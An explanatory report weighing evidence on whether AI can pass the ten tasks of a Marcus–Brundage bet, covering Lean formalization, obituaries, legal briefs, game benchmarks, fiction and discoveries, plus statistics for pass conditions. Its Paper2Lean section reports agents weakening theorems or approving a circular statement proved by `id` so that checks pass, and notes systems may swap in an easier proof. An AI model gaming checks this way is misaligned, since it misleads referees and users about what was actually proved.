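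Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has no such gaps. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in August, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, and that the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. Buzzard reviewed the result and called it a big step towards automatically formalizing the modern mathematical literature.

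This was harder than formalizing most papers would be under the 20-paper criterion, because the libraries lacked so much of the necessary mathematics. But the result was easier to check, because Mathlib already had a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and a program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement. A typical research paper has dozens of new definitions and theorems with no official formal version, so people have to compare the formal version of each one with the original.

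### The closest thing to the 20-paper test

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had an AI system formalize 20 papers in full, from a five-page classic of 1983 to a 43-page article of 2023. It works in roughly these steps:

1. An agent reads the PDF and lists every definition, lemma and theorem, together with the earlier items each one depends on.
2. A second agent writes each statement in Lean, and a third compares its meaning with the original and sends back any mistakes.
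3. Other agents plan and write the proofs, starting with the items that the rest depend on.
4. The system compiles the whole paper and accepts it only if no proof contains a placeholder.

All 20 papers passed the final step, and the output totaled 110,910 lines of Lean. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers. They judged just over 95% of the statements faithful, but found at least one unfaithful statement for seven of the 20 papers.

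One failure is a real example of the kind of error illustrated by the missing `2 *`. The original paper states in a remark that if a space has a certain property, then the solutions of a system of equations converge in a strong sense. The Lean version assumes the property and concludes that same property. Its proof is a single word, `id`, which returns the assumption unchanged. The agent that compared meanings had approved it, probably because the remark gives only the phrase "by a similar argument" and readers must work out what the argument is about.

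Errors can also arise during the proof stage. If the agents repeatedly fail to prove a theorem, the system may add assumptions that it treats as missing from the paper. This is fine when the assumption appears elsewhere in the paper. In other cases, the system has weakened the theorem in order to prove it.

The study's papers all come from one branch of mathematical optimization, whereas the bet requires different areas. The researchers also built a supporting library first, partly by formalizing a textbook on the subject. The bet might allow that, since it permits some tailoring at modest cost, but a system would need such preparation in many areas at once.

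### What if the paper is wrong?

No one can write a faithful formal proof of a false theorem, and a sample of 20 papers is likely to include at least one, because published proofs often contain small errors. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that helps authors formalize their own work. Its developers tried it on three of their papers. In one, on estimating the effects of treatments in extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The tool found a case in which a formula gave 3/2 and the correct value was 3/4. In another, 15 of 29 results needed some revision.

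Three papers chosen by their authors can't show how common such errors are, and most of the repairs largely preserved the main results. But they show why the rule of 20 out of 20 needs another clause. It would be reasonable to count a flawed paper as a success if the AI identified the error and proved the closest correct statement. Someone would then have to decide what counts as closest. *PaperFormalizer* leaves this to the author, who knows which part of the result matters most. It also asks the author when a statement has several possible meanings, and it made 94 such readings explicit in the paper on treatments. An AI working on strangers' papers couldn't consult the authors, some of whom would be dead.

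### New theorems with Lean proofs

Many of the formal proofs that made news in 2026 were of new results, which is a different achievement from translating published proofs. In August OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved ten old problems, and Quartz reported that the accompanying Lean files had no unproved steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that company staff helped with the formalization, so people had a larger part in this work than in the Fermat proof.

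In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased model found a proof that this can happen, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean.

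Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

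If so, Astra proved the theorem but did not translate the proof it was given. The bet's judges may face the same problem, because a system that is good at proving theorems could ignore a paper's argument and write one that is easier to formalize. That would satisfy someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it would not tell a referee whether the paper's argument works. The bet asks for a system that converts proofs, so a different proof of the same theorem probably shouldn't count.

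On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, a kind of mistake that formal proofs rule out, and revised 14 others.

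These manuscripts are impressive as mathematics but weak evidence that AI can formalize arbitrary published proofs. The model's successes came from a much larger set of problems, and OpenAI has formalized fewer than half of the main results so far. Under the bet, the judges would pick the papers, and the AI would have to formalize all of them.

### Who has checked the formal statements?

After a proof passes in Lean, someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Five outside physicists have done this for one of the later Millennium Prize claims, at OpenAI's request. In late October the company said that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, showing that the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists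 confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

The status of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is less clear. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. But the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Both reports could be right if the specialists checked only that Lean accepts the code.

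Anyone checking a proof also needs to look at which axioms it uses. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's two ways of evaluating the same piece of text gave different answers, which produced a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Trail of Bits points out in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean's list of the axioms used in the false proof included one the proof shouldn't need. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

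### Has anyone run the test?

No one seems to have published an attempt at the 20-paper test. The 20 optimization papers took about 2.2 billion tokens, not counting the preparation of the library or the final tidying of the proofs. Even at $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $22,000, far below the $1 million that the bet allows for each task, so cost is not the obstacle. The expensive part would be finding mathematicians in many fields who also know Lean well enough to compare the statements.

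AI can probably produce complete formal proofs for most papers that meet the bet's conditions, but it can't yet be trusted to get every statement right. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which wasn't the strongest model available, and a stronger model or a second round of checking might remove most of the errors they found. With another year until the deadline, it wouldn't be surprising if a system passed, though one wrong statement in one paper would make it fail.

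### Does the credit belong to the neural network or the proof checker?

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In a 2025 essay, he claimed that two leading models had accidentally vindicated this approach by relying on tools such as code interpreters. Lean is also a symbolic program, so critics of scaling can make the same argument about the formal proofs of 2026.

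Defenders of scaling can reply that they always expected neural networks to use tools, as mathematicians do. In the Fermat project, Claude chose the definitions, broke the proof into parts and wrote the 13 million lines. Lean mostly accepted or rejected them, although procedures such as `omega` can fill in small steps. The model was the new element, since a proof checker had been available to everyone for years.

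The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an experimental model that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad in plain text, without running code or using any other tools. Three former medalists graded its proofs. So a neural network can write a correct proof several pages long on its own, but the result doesn't show that it could write a thousand-page proof, where a single mistake can ruin everything after it. Anthropic also says that Claude uses partly finished Lean proofs to test its ideas when it looks for new results, so Lean seems to help find proofs as well as check them.

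The proofs task can't settle this dispute, because any system that passes it has to write proofs that a symbolic checker can verify. Marcus's lists don't require a neural network to work alone, so his 2022 prediction that AI would not be able to do the task in 2029 would be wrong if any system could do it by then, even one that owed much of its reliability to Lean.

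## How has AI done on the writing, legal, video-game and discovery tasks?

This section covers the remaining six of the ten tasks: writing short biographies and obituaries, writing legal briefs, learning new video games, writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Almost no human can do any of the last three. Researchers have tested AI on new games many times and measured how often it invents facts and court cases. Blind comparisons of its creative writing cover only short passages.

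### Biographies and obituaries

Marcus and Brundage rule out "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", so a judge has to check the facts in each text. Researchers do this by splitting a text into separate claims. An invented example is "Rosa Whitlock, who was born in Leeds in 1931, trained as a pharmacist before she opened the city's first bird hospital." This sentence makes at least five claims: that she was born in Leeds, that she was born in 1931, that she trained as a pharmacist, that she opened a bird hospital, and that it was the city's first. If reliable sources support four of the five, the sentence has a factual precision of 80%. A model could reach 100% by writing one safe sentence, so researchers usually also count how many supported claims a text contains.

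*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated versions of this method. FActScore's claim extraction works only for biographies. SAFE covers other subjects, rewrites vague claims and discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and compares each one with web search results.

The scores are less exact than they look. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods meant to reduce false statements, and the choice of evidence or of the AI judge changed the scores more than any of the methods did. When they removed claims irrelevant to the question, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. They used small open models, so their results don't show how accurate the best systems are.

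A biography's accuracy also depends on how well known its subject is. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that AI had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of true claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the share of false claims stayed below 2%. At least 42% of the claims about the most obscure subjects were therefore unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* attributes this to a lack of outside evidence, not to more false statements. Even if that is right, unverifiable claims are a problem under the bet, which requires reliable sources.

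Even a low error rate matters in a text of this length. If an obituary makes 50 claims and each has a 2% chance of being false, it has about a 36% chance of having no errors (0.98 to the power of 50). The word "obvious" makes the condition easier to meet, since few readers would notice a wrong graduation year. On deliberately difficult prompts, the error rate can be far higher than 2%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) mentions a set on which leading models got only about 40% of their claims right.

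These tests are harder than the bet in one respect, because the bet lets a system look things up. A system that searched newspaper archives and deleted every unsupported claim would probably do much better than a model writing from memory. No one seems to have published an error rate for obituaries written this way by the strongest models of 2026. The scores also don't measure whether the writing is engaging. Newspaper obituary writers phone relatives and colleagues, so a system that relied only on published sources might write something accurate but dull.

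### Legal briefs

A language model trained on many court documents can write a convincing citation, with party names, a court and a year, for a case that never existed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Established lawyers have also submitted AI errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized for AI hallucinations in a filing and that a Georgia prosecutor was disciplined over AI errors in a murder case.

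The number of bad filings doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed a sound brief. The growth may only mean that more people use AI. Controlled tests are better evidence, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) summarizes several. In one, commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although they retrieve real documents before answering and some sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. In another, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries. Even at the 17% rate, ten answers would all be sound only about 16% of the time, if the errors were independent.

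The rate of invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. This supports Marcus's view that scaling alone doesn't remove hallucinations, but the figures don't cover the several models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1.

Invented cases are fairly easy to catch, since a program can look up every citation in a legal database. It is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests this using briefs filed with New York's highest court. The researchers slightly altered the short explanations that follow citations, so a model must compare each explanation with the original decision.

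Liu and colleagues inserted several kinds of errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 with tools found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have to sort through many false alarms.

The bet requires briefs to be cogent and persuasive and to contain no hallucinated cases. Read literally, the last condition allows a brief to misdescribe a real case, but such a brief would hardly be cogent. The studies above measure errors, and in none of them did judges or lawyers compare briefs by AI and by people without knowing who had written which. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, says that the model approaches legal work the way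 a discerning lawyer does. This testimonial from a business customer is weak evidence that a judge would find the model's briefs persuasive.

### New video games: ARC-AGI-3

The game task requires a system to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and to solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this. Its 135 puzzle games are each played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a line, and the player has to work out that the aim is to cover every yellow target. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private to make memorization harder.

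*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains how the score rewards players who need few actions. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. A system's score on a level is based on the square of the human figure divided by the system's own number of actions. If the human figure is 10 actions and a system takes 20, the system scores 25%. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops a run at about that point. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes a system that tries everything until something works. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A system can earn up to 115% on a single level, but no more than 100% on a game.

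ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. An average person would therefore fail some games.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. François Chollet, who designed it, said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. Claude Opus 5 later reached about 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

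The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one turn to the next. A game can take hundreds of turns, and the harness sends the model a new request at each one. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model has written. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. But the higher score is more relevant to the bet, which allows a fairly elaborate harness. The gap between the two scores seems to come mostly from memory. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness. In another run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline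 on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game tried, before bonuses.

Better memory helps other models too. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that stores every past screen and lets the model retrieve and enlarge any part of it. This raised Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games from 40.68% to 100%. ARC Prize doesn't put such scores on its official leaderboard, because the public games are easier and developers can study them. This caution is justified, because one earlier harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

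### Commercial games

Unlike many of the games people buy, ARC-AGI-3 has no language, no enemies that attack while the player is thinking, and no random events. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, made short versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam. They had 106 people each play ten games for two minutes per game. The best of seven leading models from late 2025 averaged 8.5% of the median human score, even though the game paused every second to let the model choose its next move. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. They had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves.

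By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was beating the human median on ten of these games with Han and colleagues' harness. This was a very large improvement in less than a year, though ten games are a small sample. Part of the gain probably came from the harness, because the same model scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with the official setup and 99% with Han and colleagues' harness.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten commercial Game Boy games on 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or using a bomb to activate a switch. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best and completed 49.3%. Models often failed at basic steps such as lining up with an object on the screen. The researchers tested smaller, cheaper models from the big companies, so the strongest models might do considerably better.

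AI companies have shown their models playing through *Pokémon Red*, but so much has been written about that game that finishing it is weak evidence of learning. Ashok and colleagues therefore also used two little-known Pokémon games made by fans. The models answered questions about *Pokémon Red* almost perfectly, but correctly answered less than 30% of the questions about how to advance in the fan-made games. An agent with its own memory and planning system failed to get its first Pokémon in either fan-made game.

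*Game2Player* (November 2026) reports that the strongest closed models reached about 60% progress on a collection of downloadable games. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games whose rules the player must discover, and at least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Results from models that were given the rules suggest that discovering them is a main source of difficulty.

The evidence is therefore strong for turn-based puzzle games and mixed for "almost any new video game". A direct test would compare Astra, or a newer model, with people playing for the first time, on a broad sample of commercial games in the week they came out. The judges would also have to decide whether a game may pause while the model thinks, because the bet allows minutes or hours for learning a game but doesn't specify how fast the system must play.

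### Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays

The book task requires AI to write both fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement. The most informative blind study used excerpts of at most 450 words. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, asked AI models and writers trained in master of fine arts (MFA) programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, in random order, and chose the better one. They were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public.

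In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned ChatGPT on each one's complete works. The table shows how likely readers were to choose the AI excerpt, so a figure above 50% favors the AI. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI: quality | Prompted AI: match with the author's style | Fine-tuned AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: match with the author's style |
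|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, while the general readers slightly preferred the models'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing. The experts' change in preference is more informative because the general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality.

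This shows that in 2025 an AI could write a good page in another author's style, which is much easier than writing a prizewinning book. A novel of 100,000 words is more than 220 times as long as the longest excerpts. The prompts also specified the content in detail, so the AI didn't have to choose a subject or construct a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet sustain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words, though they expected this to change. A prizewinning non-fiction book also usually depends on interviews or archives, as well as good prose.

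The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may write better, but their prose still has recognizable habits. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts in a large collection. Two other models, shown texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, named the right company 98% of the time. A recognizable style isn't necessarily bad, but in the 2025 study, the MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted AI's excerpt when detection software rated it more likely to be AI-written. The same software flagged only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models.

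Some editors and prize juries may already have accepted AI writing without knowing it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) mentions accusations that published novels and prizewinning short stories contain AI-generated text, and cites a report that the horror novel *Shy Girl* had its publication cancelled over suspected AI use. Accusations don't establish that AI wrote the text, or how much a person revised it. Even a proven case would count towards the bet only if the book was of Pulitzer caliber and a person had done very little of the work.

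The evidence on screenplays tests the task less directly. In *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), more than 20 professional Chinese television screenwriters rated AI-written versions of 32 scenes from four series. Working screenwriters are sensible judges, but a scene mainly tests dialogue and staging. A film script also has to develop its characters and sustain a story for about two hours.

### Nobel-caliber discoveries

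The best-documented claims of discovery are in mathematics. When it released Astra, OpenAI announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers, and it has published both proofs. In the first, Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best known figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. The second result improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed for more than 80 years.

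These are real advances if the proofs are correct, but they improve known bounds on old questions, and OpenAI says only that Astra "helped" with the first. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a stronger candidate because it addresses a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the judges could accept a result of similar importance. They would also have to decide whether the proof was paradigm-shifting. The mathematicians NPR interviewed had learned very little from it, so it has probably not changed how they work yet, though it may once they have studied it further.

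The claims outside mathematics are harder to assess. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman's account of a physicist who gave an OpenAI model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. Brockman didn't identify the physicist or the problem, so nobody can check the story from his account. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a more specific example from late 2025, when the physicist Steve Hsu described an automated system that had found a new result in quantum physics, though a new result is a much lower standard than a paradigm shift.

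The same paper described paradigm-shifting innovation by machines as "well outside our reach". It appeared in spring 2026, when the best model scored 0.50% on the paper's own games, and that figure was out of date by September. Playing small games with fixed rules is very different from changing a science, but such fast progress is a reason not to rely too much on the paper's judgement. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledge that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics but deny that this amounts to general intelligence.

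It is also hard to say how much credit for a discovery belongs to the AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. People chose the problem and designed and trained the system to solve it, so AlphaFold's success would not meet the bet's condition of little or no human involvement. OpenAI's agents did far more of the work on Navier–Stokes, but mathematicians had already stated precisely what a solution would have to prove. A scientist who changes a field often has to find the right question first, and none of these examples shows an AI doing that.

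## How can one decide whether an open-ended task has been passed?

The descriptions of the ten tasks use words such as "reliably", "engaging" and "almost any", which two fair-minded judges could interpret differently. A pass condition replaces these words with a rule for what performance counts as passing, over which cases and with what help. It has to specify at least seven things, and changing any one of them can reverse the verdict.

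A hypothetical system attempting the novel task gives acceptable answers to 95% of questions about new thrillers and romances. People who have read the same books once score 93%, so the system passes under the rules in the second column of this table. Each row changes one of those rules and keeps the others. All the figures are invented.

| What to fix | Original rule | Changed rule | Result after the change |
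|---|---|---|---|
| Population of cases | New thrillers and romances | A quarter of the novels have an unreliable narrator or a scrambled timeline, and the system scores 80% on those | Fails with 91% |
| Choice of cases | Random novels, with questions written before anyone sees an answer | A critic keeps only the kinds of question that earlier models got wrong | Fails with perhaps 70% |
| Human baseline | One reader answering from memory (93%) | Three readers who confer with the book open (99%) | Fails with the same 95% |
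| Success rate | At least the human average | All 20 questions about a novel right | Succeeds on only 36% of novels |
| Attempts | The first answer counts | The system must be right all three times someone asks | Fails with 86% |
| Cost and help | Developers may add software that keeps track of characters and events | The model gets only the text | Fails with perhaps 90% |
| Judges | Readers who accept any reasonable answer | A marker who sticks to an answer key and rejects 3% of good answers | Fails with 92% |

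Readers would probably also do worse on novels with scrambled timelines, which is a good reason to measure the human baseline on the same books.

Whether a system passes can depend on which human baseline it is compared with. Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* reports a test of 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. The average person scored 66%, but the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct one for every question. A system that scored 80% would therefore be well above the average person but well below the group.

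Help given in the prompt can also change a score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate against human professionals by five percentage points. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left out some of the context, such as where to find certain data. Someone who writes a careful prompt is doing part of the job, so a pass condition should specify who writes the prompt and whether they may see the test cases first.

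What a score means depends on which questions are asked. Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, recommended writing questions that are easy for people but hard for computers, on subjects such as time, causality and the human body. One such question, which Paritosh and Marcus cite, is whether a watermelon can be folded. These questions are good at exposing weaknesses, but a system that fails half of them might fail far fewer of the questions people ordinarily ask.

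An average score can also hide a weakness in one skill. Paritosh and Marcus cite research showing that human comprehension consists of many distinct skills, including following a text's organization, drawing inferences and recognizing a writer's purpose. If 15% of the questions are about motives, a system that gets a third of those wrong and everything else right still scores 95%.

### How many successes are enough?

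The proofs task requires success on 20 papers out of 20. This sounds very demanding, but it is fairly weak evidence of reliability. If a system succeeds with probability *r* on each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of *n* successes in a row is *r*^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest reliability that such a run supports with 95% confidence:

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

A system that succeeds only 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so 20 straight successes can't confidently rule out reliability that low. With the same confidence, it takes 29 successes in a row to support 90% reliability, 59 to support 95% and 299 to support 99%.

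A rule that allows no errors also rejects good systems. A system that is right 95% of the time gets 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. The next table compares that rule with two that allow some errors.

| True success rate | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 18 out of 20 | Chance of at least 93 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% | 87% |
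| 99% | 82% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Allowing two errors in 20 cases passes most systems that are right 95% of the time, but also two thirds of those that are right 90% of the time. With 100 cases, the rule separates the two groups much better. For novels, where even good readers make mistakes, a long test that allows a few errors is clearly better than requiring a perfect run. The readers who checked claims for Karpinska and colleagues were right 97.4% of the time, and at that rate they would get 299 in a row right only about once in 2,600 tries.

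These calculations treat every question as independent. Twenty questions about one novel are not fully independent, because a reader who misunderstands the narrator in chapter 1 may get six of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per novel and ρ measures how strongly results within a novel are correlated. If ρ is 0.1, which is a guess, 400 questions about 20 novels carry as much information as about 138 independent ones. Asking a few questions about many novels is therefore better than asking many questions about a few, though it takes more work because somebody has to read each novel.

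Independence is an even worse assumption for the bet as a whole. If each of the ten tasks had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of at least eight successes would be 68%. But the outcomes are linked, because a model that stops inventing facts will improve at biographies, legal briefs and film summaries, and a strict panel of judges could fail several tasks for the same reason. If all ten tasks always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least eight successes would be 80%. The difference is much larger when each task is less likely to succeed. At 60% per task, independence gives a 17% chance of at least eight successes, and complete dependence gives 60%. At 90% per task, complete dependence slightly lowers the chance, from 93% to 90%. Anyone who multiplies separate forecasts for the ten tasks could therefore be badly wrong about who will win.

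### One success, one failure and no attempt

By the formula above, a single successful demonstration supports a reliability of only 5%, and even that assumes that the developer didn't choose the best of many attempts. Soon after Marcus and Brundage published their bet, a reader objected that it seemed open to cherry-picking, because any system might produce one brief without invented cases by luck. The objection is weaker for the novel and code tasks, which include the word "reliably", but it applies to the legal and biography tasks as written.

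A single success is more informative when luck is unlikely to explain it. Nobody proves a deep theorem by guessing, so one new proof shows that a system can sometimes find such proofs. The bet also includes discoveries and prizewinning books, and a person needs only one of those to be famous. One success matters less for cooking dinner or answering questions about a novel, because people value those abilities for being dependable.

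Critics can make a system look less reliable than it is. If a system is right 99% of the time, a critic who tries 300 questions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. An article that prints only the failures will make this system look much like one that fails half the time. Davis and Marcus avoided this problem by releasing all their GPT-3 tests, including the successes. Without such a record, readers can't tell how many questions the critic tried to find the failures.

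A single failure still disproves a claim that a system never makes mistakes. Some failures are also serious enough to matter even if they are rare. For example, a cook who poisons one guest in a thousand isn't competent. So a pass condition may need a limit on dangerous errors as well as a required success rate.

One remedy for selective criticism is to ask critics to choose their tests in advance. In 2023 the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* called on Marcus to write a new set of prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and would mostly still work on GPT-5. The post also accepted Marcus's warning against testing a model on famous examples word for word, since they are probably in its training data. A critic could address both concerns by giving a sealed set of new prompts to a referee, who would open it when the next model came out. In the dispute over AI pictures, this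 would have shown whether new failures were as easy to find as Marcus said.

If nobody has attempted a task, recording a failure makes AI look weaker than the evidence warrants, and assuming success because related scores are high makes it look stronger. The bet's clause on untried tasks only partly avoids these errors, because it leaves the judges to estimate the result. The simplest solution is to have three verdicts, "passed", "failed" and "untested", and to name someone who must run the test before the deadline if no developer does.

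### Setting the questions in advance: the example of *Jaws*

Statistics can't determine what counts as a right answer about a story. In the comments on Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on Marcus and scaling, a reader trained as a literary critic proposed having a panel of three to five experts settle this beforehand. The panel would choose the film or novel, write roughly 20 questions and work out the range of acceptable answers. They would then put the questions to ordinary people and give the judges a written record of the replies. The teams entering AI systems would not see the questions.

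The commenter worked through some questions about Steven Spielberg's *Jaws*, and considered how complete each answer should be:

| Question | Proposed answer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| How many sharks die? | Two, one of which people mistake for the killer | The number alone isn't enough; the answer must distinguish the two |
| How many people does the shark kill? | Five | Four would do, because one death happens off screen |
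| Why is the mayor reluctant to close the beaches? | The town depends on summer tourists | The system must get this, since the film nearly says it |
| Why does a woman offer $3,000 for killing the shark? | It killed her son | The system must get this, although it takes an inference |
| Why did Quint become a shark hunter? | Sharks killed many of the men around him after his ship sank | Ask people first |

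The last question shows why the human trial is useful. Quint's ordeal explains his hatred of sharks, but the commenter pointed out that it could equally have made him afraid of the sea. If half the viewers gave another sensible explanation, it would be unfair to fail a machine for doing so. The commenter also thought Marcus underestimated how hard it is to get even the literal events right, since professional critics and Wikipedia's plot summaries sometimes get them wrong.

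One of the sample questions asks what significance the film attaches to Sheriff Brody's being a native of Amity, the town where the story takes place. But Brody is a newcomer, and the commenter's own notes describe him and his wife as outsiders. A system that corrected the question would deserve full marks, but a marker with an answer key might give it none. Such flaws are common. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) used an AI model to check an older set of 4,223 questions about books, and the model changed the question or its answer in 38% of cases. Many of the changes were trivial, but others corrected false assumptions or wrong answers.

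Some questions have no settled answer. People who have seen *The Sound of Music* many times may still disagree about how sympathetic the Baroness is to the Nazis. When a reader raised this example under the bet, Marcus replied that machines need not be magic and that he would accept "hard to say, here are some considerations in each direction" as a great answer. This standard is sensible for ambiguous questions, but a system could avoid committing itself by giving the same answer to every difficult question. The human trial would help here too, by showing which questions divide viewers and which have a clear answer.

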